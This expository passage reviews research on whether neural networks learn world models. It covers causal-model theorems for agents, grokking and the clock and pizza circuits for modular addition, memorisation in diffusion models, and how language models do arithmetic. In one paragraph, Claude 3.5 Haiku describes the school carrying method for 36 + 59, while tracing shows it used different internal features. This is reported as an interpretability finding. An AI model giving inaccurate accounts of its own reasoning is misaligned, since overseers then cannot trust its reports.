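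Enough interventions of this sort let Richens and Everitt recover all the causal relations among the variables that affect the score. The result is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent falls slightly short, the result is approximate and may miss weak causal links. It holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones in which some variable happens to make no difference to the average score. It also requires that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, and that the agent copes with mixtures of changes to every relevant variable, which no doctor could do.

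Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Anything someone could compute from the model, they could also compute from the agent's decisions under all those changes. This equivalence does not show how the agent reaches its decisions.

The theorem is perhaps more useful in reverse. Figures for how often a disease and a symptom occur together usually don't show which causes the other. When they don't, the theorem implies that no method trained only on those figures can guarantee good decisions after every change to the disease or the symptom, unless it makes further assumptions.

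### Agents that reach many goals

A second paper by a team that includes Richens and Everitt, *General agents contain world models*, varies the goals and keeps the environment fixed. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher in the next step. For every goal with up to $n$ parts, the agent must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

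Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, which opens with an unknown probability $p$ on each push. The robot's first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most $r$ times in ten pushes or that it opens more than $r$ times. If $p$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 6, the first goal succeeds only 35% of the time, so the second is the better choice. If $r$ is 7, the first goal succeeds 62% of the time and becomes the better choice. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch at 7 can infer that $p$ lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes and a switch at 70, the range shrinks to between 0.694 and 0.704.

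For agents that are less than perfect, the paper proves that the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 0.7 is accurate to within about 0.07. For a probability of 0.01, the error bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned much about rare events.

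By contrast, agents that only have to bring about the right state in the next step need the best action for each target, but not the probability that it will work. The paper proves that nobody can recover those probabilities from the agents' choices. This fits the doubters' suspicion that short tasks don't require much of an internal model.

The researchers also tested a version of the method on agents in random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee put no meaningful limit on the error in the recovered probabilities. The probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

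These results covered agents whose actions are fully determined by the goal and the history. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends them to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. For random agents the theorem requires $\delta$ to be below one half, and the sticky door shows why. Exactly one of the two goals comes true for any sequence of ten pushes, so an agent that chooses between them by coin toss succeeds half the time. Whatever $p$ is, that is at least half as good as the best choice, even though the agent's choices contain no information about the door.

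### Extracted from behaviour or represented inside

*General agents contain world models* proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, and leaves open whether the agent uses one, for instance to plan. But it adds that the network's activations must also encode the model, since they determine what the agent does.

That last step is true only in a weak sense. Activations on one input determine one action, but an observer had to combine the robot's actions across a series of different goals to estimate how often the door opens. So no single set of activations has to contain the probability.

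A table could supply the same answers. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 2,000 transition probabilities, so a table with 50 either-or answers for each would have 100,000 entries. Anyone could extract a decent model of the world from this table, although none of its entries is a probability. Similarly, if the conversations stored in Block's machine were always accurate, a patient reader could learn a great deal about the world from them, even though the machine only looks things up.

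The defender of line 4 can appeal to counting again. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals with $n$ parts grows doubly exponentially with $n$, so no table could cover them all as $n$ increases. An agent that really achieved all of them would need something more compact. But he also shows that a much smaller family of goals, which grows only exponentially, is enough for extracting the model. The appeal to compactness also brings back the problem with line 3, that many things other than a model are compact. The theorems do establish that a successful agent of the required kind must have *absorbed* the information in a model. This rules out agents that have learned nothing about how their world works, but it does not settle how agents represent what they have learned.

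### When the cheapest solution has the right variables

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves a result about whether a network trained only on data will represent the hidden variables behind the data, or a scrambled version of them that fits equally well. The researchers assume that a few hidden variables generate the data and that the data determine those variables completely. The data alone can't rule out the scrambled version, for the same reason that they couldn't rule out the odd rule about the yellow pixel, so the researchers add an inductive bias towards simple functions.

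They treat every variable as a string of bits with values of 1 or −1. Any function of these bits can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of bits in any one product. They measure a solution's complexity by adding up the degrees of its parts.

For example, suppose the hidden bits are $a$ and $b$, and the network sees $x_1 = a$ and $x_2 = ab$. Since $a^2$ is always 1, the network can recover $b$ as $x_1 x_2$. If its only task is to output $b$, the direct solution has degree 2. Recovering both hidden bits first takes degree 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, and reading off the answer adds 1 more, for a total of 4. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that, for any single task, computing the hidden variables first never lowers the total degree.

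When the network has many tasks, such as $a + 2b$ and $a + 3b$, each still takes 2 units if the network computes it directly from the data. If the network first recovers $a$ and $b$, which takes 3 units, each task then takes only 1. From the fourth task onwards, the solution with the hidden variables takes fewer units in total. Predicting the next token in varied text arguably amounts to doing a very large number of tasks at once, so the result gives some support to Sutskever's argument that a good predictor has to learn about what produced the text.

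Varied tasks alone do not favour representing the hidden variables separately. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the information is equally good on average. But if simple functions of the hidden variables appear even slightly more often, then as the number of tasks grows, the best solution represents each variable separately, though the variables' order and signs may differ.

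This is the only one of these theorems to show that a trained system represents the variables internally, and it needs strong assumptions to do so. The network has to find exactly the simplest solution, while real training only tends towards simple ones. Some tasks must also have a hidden variable as their direct answer, although the researchers suspect that this condition is often unnecessary. Because the theorem covers only the simplest way to succeed at many tasks, it doesn't rule out other networks that succeed just as well in a more complicated way.

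Which solutions a network can represent easily also depends on its design. Freeborn explains that with the usual non-linear function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, a network's output is made up of flat pieces. Such a network can follow a parabola closely inside the training range by joining many short straight segments, but outside that range it continues in a straight line. Zhang, Chen and Chen replaced half of these functions with ones that square their input or leave it unchanged, and the networks continued parabolas much better. A similar change roughly halved a transformer's errors on unfamiliar speeds and sizes in two tasks modelled on those of Kang and colleagues, a thrown ball and a collision. Both versions had almost no error in training, so no one could have told from training performance which would generalise better.

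### Same outputs, different insides

Passing even the hardest tests on unfamiliar cases would reveal what is inside a network if there were only one sensible way to pass them. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, built a case against the idea that there is only one. Each input was a 32-by-32-pixel picture of one red or blue object on a black background, together with a bit for one of two moves. The network had to draw the object shifted by five pixels. Two shapes, two colours and two moves gave eight combinations, and training covered four of them. Three others differed from some training combination in one respect, and the last differed from every training combination in at least two.

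Three standard designs, including a transformer, did well on new pictures of the training combinations, but none produced a correct picture of the last combination. A network the researchers designed themselves got 100%. It produced its output by copying pixels from the input, and the researchers had built in a tendency to copy whole rows and columns.

Because this network copies pixels, the researchers could trace where each one came from. They found that it had moved rows and columns into place without grouping the object's pixels together. When they trained the same design to rotate objects, it no longer generalised to the farthest combination. They conclude that high scores on unfamiliar cases are not enough to show that a network has learned features it could recombine in new tasks, and that researchers need to examine the features as well.

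The warning is fair, but the example weakens line 4 less than it may seem to. Moving rows and columns is a correct and compact way to shift a picture, so the network had arguably learned the rule that governs its small domain. It didn't represent objects, but the task didn't require that. The network that failed at rotation was trained separately, and its failure reveals a limit of the design more than a gap in what the first network had learned.

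In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compare the internal structure of networks more directly. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing which ones to develop further. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures, and the results looked almost identical. But in the bred network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest intact. Similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. The researchers call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

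The networks are tiny, and it is only a hypothesis that large models have the same defect. The comparison also involves no unseen cases, because training covered the whole picture, but this makes it a clean test of whether networks that behave the same also have the same internal structure. The two networks agree almost perfectly on every input they will ever receive, so testing every output would reveal almost nothing about how they differ internally. The difference appears only when someone looks inside the networks and changes a weight.

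## Networks that pass from memorising to a compact rule

Researchers have studied the inner workings of a small network trained on addition modulo 113 and can explain nearly everything it does. The network first memorised its training sums and later learned a rule, and the researchers could follow the change as it happened.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables like the addition table. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all the entries right. The team called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

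The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 61 comes after 60. To average neighbouring entries, it would have had to learn which entries were neighbours.

The delay depended on the amount of data. With large training sets, accuracy on training and test entries rose closer together. Near the smallest training set that worked, cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the delay by 40 to 50% in a table of permutations. For some tables, the network never generalised in the time allowed. For example, it only memorised the table for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, even when it trained on 95% of the entries. That formula is short, so the existence of a short rule doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

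### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the addition table modulo 113. It soon fitted these 3,831 sums, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it also got nearly all of the other 8,938 right. The researchers then worked out how the trained network computed its answers.

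The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It uses five such circles, each divided into 113 equal steps of about 3.19°. Adding 1 to a number moves its position by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, depending on the circle. This number of steps is the circle's frequency, $k$. The number $a$ is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents this position by the coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.

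To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles, but it has only the coordinates. If we call the two angles $A$ and $B$, a pair of identities from school trigonometry gives the coordinates of their sum:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each dial:

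$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so the $c$ equal to $a + b$ modulo 113 gets the highest score.

We can work out 60 + 70 on the dial with frequency 14. The number 60 is $60 \times 14 = 840$ steps round. Seven full turns take up 791 of them and leave 49, which is 156.1°. For 70, the 980 steps leave 76 after eight full turns, which is 242.1°. The coordinates are (−0.914, 0.405) and (−0.468, −0.884), so the identities give

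$$(-0.914)(-0.468) - (0.405)(-0.884) \approx 0.79$$

$$(0.405)(-0.468) + (-0.914)(-0.884) \approx 0.62.$$

The point (0.79, 0.62) lies at about 38.2°. The number 17 is 238 steps round the circle, or two full turns and 12 steps, which is also 38.2°. So 17, the correct answer, gets the top score. The network never has to subtract 113 from 130, because going round the circle has the same effect.

One dial barely separates 17 from 9 and 25. Moving eight numbers in either direction turns this dial by 112 steps, one short of a full turn, so 9 and 25 sit next to 17 and score 0.998, compared with 1 for 17. On the other dials they are mostly further away. If all five dials count equally, 17 scores 5 in total, while 9 and 25 each score about 1.4.

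Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the circles in its activations, since their presence alone would not prove it. In the 512-unit layer before the output, they identified ten directions, two for each dial, that carry the coordinates of the sum. When they kept only these ten, the network's loss (its average penalty for giving the right answer too little probability) fell by half. When they removed the ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

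By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definitions, the position of the sum on the dials counts as a learned model, because no linear function of the two input symbols can compute it. It also comes close to being causally complete, as they suggested might happen in such networks. But it is not emergent, because the output scores contain the same information.

### Two measures of progress

Once the researchers knew the final rule, they could return to earlier versions of the network and measure the rule separately from the memorised answers. The network's scores for all pairs of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, and the rule uses only waves with the five frequencies.

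To calculate the *restricted loss*, the researchers kept only the waves at the rule's five frequencies, so this loss falls as the rule improves. To calculate the *excluded loss*, they deleted those five frequencies and tested what was left on the training sums. Memorised answers involve waves of many frequencies, so most of the memorised information survives this deletion. The excluded loss is therefore low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the rule.

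Training went through three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The rule was forming during the middle phase, but for 8,000 epochs this did not show in the test loss. Test performance improved suddenly only when the network lost its memorised answers. Someone who looked at the test score at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training data, although most of the rule was already in place.

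A practical drawback of these measures is that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when a new network would generalise.

### Why the rule wins

The memorised answers and the rule both fit the training sums, so the data can't explain why one replaces the other. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large parameters. The optimiser then minimises

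$$L_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{fit}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower $L_{\text{fit}}$ by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger parameters. It therefore pays to rely on whichever circuit (a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers) gets the highest scores out of the smallest parameters. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

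"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking needs a circuit that generalises and one that only memorises, and that the generalising circuit must be both more efficient and slower to learn. The paper tests this in a simple simulation where training adjusts how much each of two ready-made tables of answers contributes to the output. When the generalising table was less efficient, it never became the main contributor. When training could strengthen both tables equally fast, the simulation generalised without a delay.

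Efficiency also depends on how much data there is. Memorising an extra training sum takes larger parameters, while the rule handles it with the parameters it already has. This resembles the comparison of description lengths, with the size of the parameters in place of bits. Memorising should therefore be more efficient until the dataset reaches some critical size, above which the rule should be.

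The researchers derived several predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113. To study memorising by itself, they trained networks on random labels. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, whereas networks that used the rule did not. The researchers also trained networks on the whole table until they had learned the rule, then continued training them on only part of it. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the missing sums fell to nearly zero, which they called "ungrokking". The dataset size at which this happened was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts.

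Ungrokking is striking because training replaced the network's correct rule with memorised answers, even though the rule still fitted every sum in the smaller dataset.

When the training set is near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six ended with only partial accuracy on the test sums, such as 83%. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for a long time before they generalised fully.

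Power and colleagues' best-known run is a problem for this explanation because it used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, and suggest that ordinary training may mildly favour efficient circuits even without weight decay.

Later research supports a link between weight decay and the length of the delay. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) used simpler linear models to derive a prediction for weak weight decay: the delay should be inversely proportional to the product of the weight decay strength and the learning rate (the size of each training step). Measured delays in modular addition followed the prediction. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay to how much larger the parameters are when the network has memorised than when it has generalised. In sparse parity, a task about whether a few chosen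 bits contain an odd number of 1s, the parameters ended up larger than they had been at memorisation. The theory predicts no grokking in that case, and the networks generalised without a delay.

Other results suggest that weight decay is one of several pressures that can have this effect. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes networks that grokked modular addition under different penalties. With a penalty on the parameters' absolute values, the sum of their squares, which is the usual measure of their size, rose even as the network generalised. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the delay can persist without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), weight decay helps mainly by stopping the network from just scaling up its parameters. Scaling up makes the network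 more confident without changing its answers, and rounding errors can eventually halt learning. Most of these findings fit the idea that training favours simple solutions, but the sum of squared parameters is not always the right measure of simplicity.

A long delay before generalisation is not evidence of a rule, either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed the same delay in much simpler methods, including linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it from arithmetic tables.

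### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' network has to multiply coordinates, which it can do with attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and held attention constant in some of them so that it could not multiply. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy, but used a different procedure. The researchers named the original procedure the clock and the new one the pizza.

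A pizza network averages the two positions. In the earlier example, the midpoint between the points at 156.1° and 242.1° lies in the direction of 199.1°. Doubling that angle gives 398.2°, which is 38.2° after subtracting a full turn, the position of 17 again. The network doubles the angle using absolute values, which its ordinary layers compute easily. It is called a pizza network because the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of opposite slices of the circle.

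If two numbers sit nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The pizza's score on one dial therefore has an extra factor:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The factor is 0.73 in the example and close to 0 for numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used it to tell the two procedures apart. When they restricted a network with fixed attention to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The restricted network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The full network avoids these errors by combining several circles.

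Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock, and those that depended more on their ordinary layers tended to learn the pizza. Many learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy passed a strict test for circular arrangements. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later.

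The clock and the pizza have different formulas but may share an underlying method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as 9, 17 and 25 on the dial with frequency 14, and only one candidate fits all the frequencies.

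The number of frequencies can also vary with the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained by back-propagation to add modulo 31 needed 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, compared with 9.3 for networks trained by an alternative called DFC. Whether two such networks have the same model of addition therefore depends on how detailed a description we use.

### Image generators that agree

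Image generators are much harder to analyse internally than a one-layer network, but researchers can test in another way whether they depend on particular training examples. Most of the relevant work concerns diffusion models, which learn to restore pictures that have had noise added. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

The best restoration of a noisy picture $y$ is $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$, the average of all the clean pictures $x$ that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. If the training pictures were the only possible ones, this average would approach one of them as the noise decreased to zero. A model that fitted its training set perfectly would therefore produce copies of training pictures, so a model can produce new pictures only if its fit is imperfect.

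In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on face photographs, with no pictures shared between the two training sets. They then started both networks from the same noise. With up to 100 training pictures each, the networks produced near copies of pictures from their own sets. With 1,000, the results still resembled training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble pictures in either set.

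The researchers replaced the entire training set, which is a much stronger test of memorisation than leaving out one example at a time, and the output hardly changed. At that size, the networks can't have been relying on particular stored faces.

However, this agreement does not show that the networks are right about faces, because two networks of the same design could share the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues say their definition of generalisation leaves this possibility open. They found that the networks break a noisy picture down into wave-like patterns that follow its contours and fill its smooth areas, then weaken the patterns that are probably noise. The networks used such patterns even after training on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better. Part of their agreement therefore came from their design. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative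 Models* (2025) found further evidence of such built-in tendencies in convolutional diffusion models, but not in transformer ones.

New pictures do not prove generalisation either. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, describes an intermediate stage in which a model repeatedly generates pictures that are close to one another but not to any training picture. In older memory networks, similar "spurious" patterns can be blends of stored ones. The repeated pictures are most common at training-set sizes between those that lead to copying and those that lead to generalisation. Wider networks, which can memorise more, need larger training sets to make the transition.

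Whether a diffusion model generalises or memorises also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models begin to generate good new samples after about the same training time whatever the size of the dataset. Memorisation begins later, after a time that grows in proportion to the number of examples. These models therefore generalise first and memorise only if training continues, which is the reverse of grokking. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) suggests that most practical datasets are so large that training ends before memorisation would begin.

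### Learning an invented grammar

A researcher who invents a language knows its exact rules, which nobody can list for photographs. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, studied diffusion models that learn invented languages. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. The rules replace it with a short string of symbols, then replace each of those with another string, and so on for a fixed number of levels. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) compares this structure to that of a picture, in which scenes consist of objects and objects consist of parts.

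If each symbol has $m$ possible expansions into $s$ symbols, and there are $v$ symbols at each level, then *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) gives the number of possible sentences of length $d$ as

$$v\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}.$$

With eight symbols at each level, four expansions into pairs for each symbol and three rounds of expansion, a grammar has 96 rules. They generate $8 \times 4^7 = 131{,}072$ sentences of eight symbols. Only one in 128 eight-symbol strings is valid, so a model that regularly produced new valid sentences would have to have learned something about the rules.

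Favero shows that the number of training sentences needed to learn such a grammar grows polynomially with sentence length, while the number of possible sentences grows exponentially. For long sentences, a model can therefore learn the rules from a tiny fraction of the language.

*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports accuracy at each level of the grammar for training sets of different sizes. The networks were large enough to memorise their training sentences, so the researchers stopped training once performance on separate validation sentences no longer improved. They also checked that the models had not simply copied training sentences. The size of the training set therefore affects how much of the grammar a model learns, but whether the model goes on to copy also depends on when training stops.

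These experiments still test the models only by the sentences they produce. Success with so few examples makes a compact description of the grammar likely, but it doesn't show what form that description takes inside the network. The case for a compact rule is stronger in modular addition, because researchers found the parts of the rule and the network failed without them. Test scores could not have shown that the network used this rule, since they stayed low for thousands of epochs while the rule was forming, and the clock, pizza and unexplained networks all reached 100%.

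## Generalisation from local rules and heuristics

The small networks that learned modular addition were trained only on that task, whereas large language models learn ordinary arithmetic from text on many subjects. Two teams examined how large language models do arithmetic and reached conclusions that seem incompatible. One team found a collection of narrow rules, and the other found a version of the clock algorithm.

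### A bag of rules for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. The problems used the four basic operations on two numbers from 0 to 300. To find the parts of a model that mattered, the researchers replaced one component's activations with those from a different problem and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of its performance on a given operation. (A neuron here is a single number in a layer's activations.)

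For each of these neurons, the team drew a map with the first number of the problem on one axis and the second on the other, shaded by how active the neuron was. Many maps had simple shapes. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. On 226 − 68, it therefore slightly raised the score of 158, but also the scores of many wrong answers. Other neurons were active when the first number was even, when the result had a certain remainder or pattern of digits, or when the two numbers were equal.

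An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. For each candidate rule, it listed the problems that fit the rule and an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active (for some rules, it also counted how much the neuron promoted the right answer). If the two lists overlapped by more than 60%, the neuron counted as following the rule. The procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because each neuron was tested against many rules, and some are broad. For example, "the first number is even" fits half of all problems, so a neuron with no preference would score about 50% on it.

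Switching off neurons gave better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Several rules support each answer, so the researchers also switched off neurons from many of the rules that applied to a particular problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer left almost no correct answers. Switching off the same number of important neurons chosen at random reduced accuracy much less.

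Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising and following an algorithm. They also found that, on average, more neurons had applicable rules on the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than on those it got right, but together these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The errors therefore seem to come from rules that apply unevenly or weakly, rather than from missing rules.

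### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced an example of such vague rules picking out one correct answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable imitation of the model from 30 million "features", each of which responds to a particular kind of input, and mapped how one feature influenced another. They then tested the resulting diagrams by changing activations in the original model.

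For 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel. In one, features for numbers roughly the size of 36 and 59 lead to a feature for totals near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for totals ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

A hypothetical program shows how well this division of labour can work. It splits the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 blocks of five. One table, with 400 entries, gives the smallest possible total for each pair of blocks. Another, with 100 entries, gives the last digit of the total for each pair of last digits. For 36 + 59, the blocks start at 35 and 55, so the total is at least 90. Each number is at most four above the start of its block, so the total is at most 98. The second table gives a last digit of 5, so the total must be 95.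 The range always covers nine consecutive numbers, and no two of them share a last digit. The program therefore gets all 10,000 sums right with 500 entries, although neither table alone can determine any of them.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the features that produced the 95 in that conversation were the same ones as before. A language model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used. However, the tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their diagrams leave out much of what the model does.

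### The trigonometric account

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a more unified account of how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, the activations for a number combine a position along a line with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The researchers call this arrangement a helix, because a line and a circle together make the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by the clock method, combining the helix positions of the two numbers into the position of their total.

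On the circle of ten, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where every number ending in 5 lies. On the circle of a hundred, each step is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and they add up to 342°, the position of 95. But 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away, so a little noise would leave only the sum's rough size. One circle therefore gives the last digit and the other the approximate size, much as the two paths in Claude do.

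To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activations for that number with the fitted helix position of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the right number's real activations raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the order of the numbers matters.

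Both studies examine GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their descriptions of individual neurons are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to the circle of ten will be active for all totals with a certain last digit, and one that responds to the circle of a hundred will be active for a range of totals. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both as heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons as mixtures of a line and waves with the four periods. When they replaced the real neurons with these simplified versions, the model kept about 75% of the performance.

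The two accounts disagree about whether the neurons share an intermediate result. In the bag-of-heuristics account, many independent rules each add to the scores of possible answers. In the trigonometric account, layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build a representation of the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues began their neuron analysis of GPT-J at layer 17, the first layer where a probe could decode the answer. Some of their heuristics may therefore be neurons that respond to a total that earlier layers had already computed.

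This doesn't establish that GPT-J uses an algorithm, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns the positions of two numbers on the helix into the position of their sum, and a collection of narrow rules could carry out that step. The evidence was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. They also accept that the clock may be "one method of an ensemble".

The method also doesn't seem to work for all numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums below 100 right, but only 23% in the tests with numbers up to 300. The first test used more helpful prompts, which explains some of the difference. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found an abrupt change in GPT-J's representation of numbers at 100, which a general rule for addition would not require. The most plausible reading of both studies is that the models represent the total within a limited range, and that nobody yet knows how they compute it.

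### New pictures from old patches

A theory based on local rules can predict what an image generator will produce. Diffusion models can make new pictures because their fit is imperfect. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute this imperfect fit to the design of convolutional networks. At each step, such a network computes each pixel's new value from a limited patch around it, using the same calculation at every position.

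The researchers derived the best possible restoration under these two limits. If $y$ is the noisy patch around a pixel, the restored value of the pixel is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_q w_q\, q_0, \qquad w_q \propto e^{-\lVert y - q\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $q$ runs over every patch of the same size in the training pictures, $q_0$ is the pixel at the centre of $q$, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise (the formula leaves out a rescaling). The weights $w_q$ add up to 1, so the result is an average in which the training patches most like the noisy one count most. As the noise falls, a single training patch dominates at each pixel, but the dominant patches at distant pixels can come from different pictures. The finished image is a mosaic of training patches, often in places where they never appeared in the training pictures.

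In the simplest example, the training set has two pictures, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula can produce any black and white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, and there are nearly 4.9 million such patterns for a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges join up.

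Kamb and Ganguli then gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the results picture by picture. They had to measure one thing in the trained networks, the size of the patch, which shrinks as generation proceeds. On four standard collections of small pictures, the median $r^2$, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between about 0.9 and 0.96 for the better of two versions of the formula. (For one network trained on faces, that was a version in which patches stay in their original places.)

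The theory also reproduces a familiar mistake. Generators trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often produced the same extra limbs from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a region that is turning into a leg is too far from the other legs for their number to affect it. The trousers can therefore end up with too many legs even if each leg looks right.

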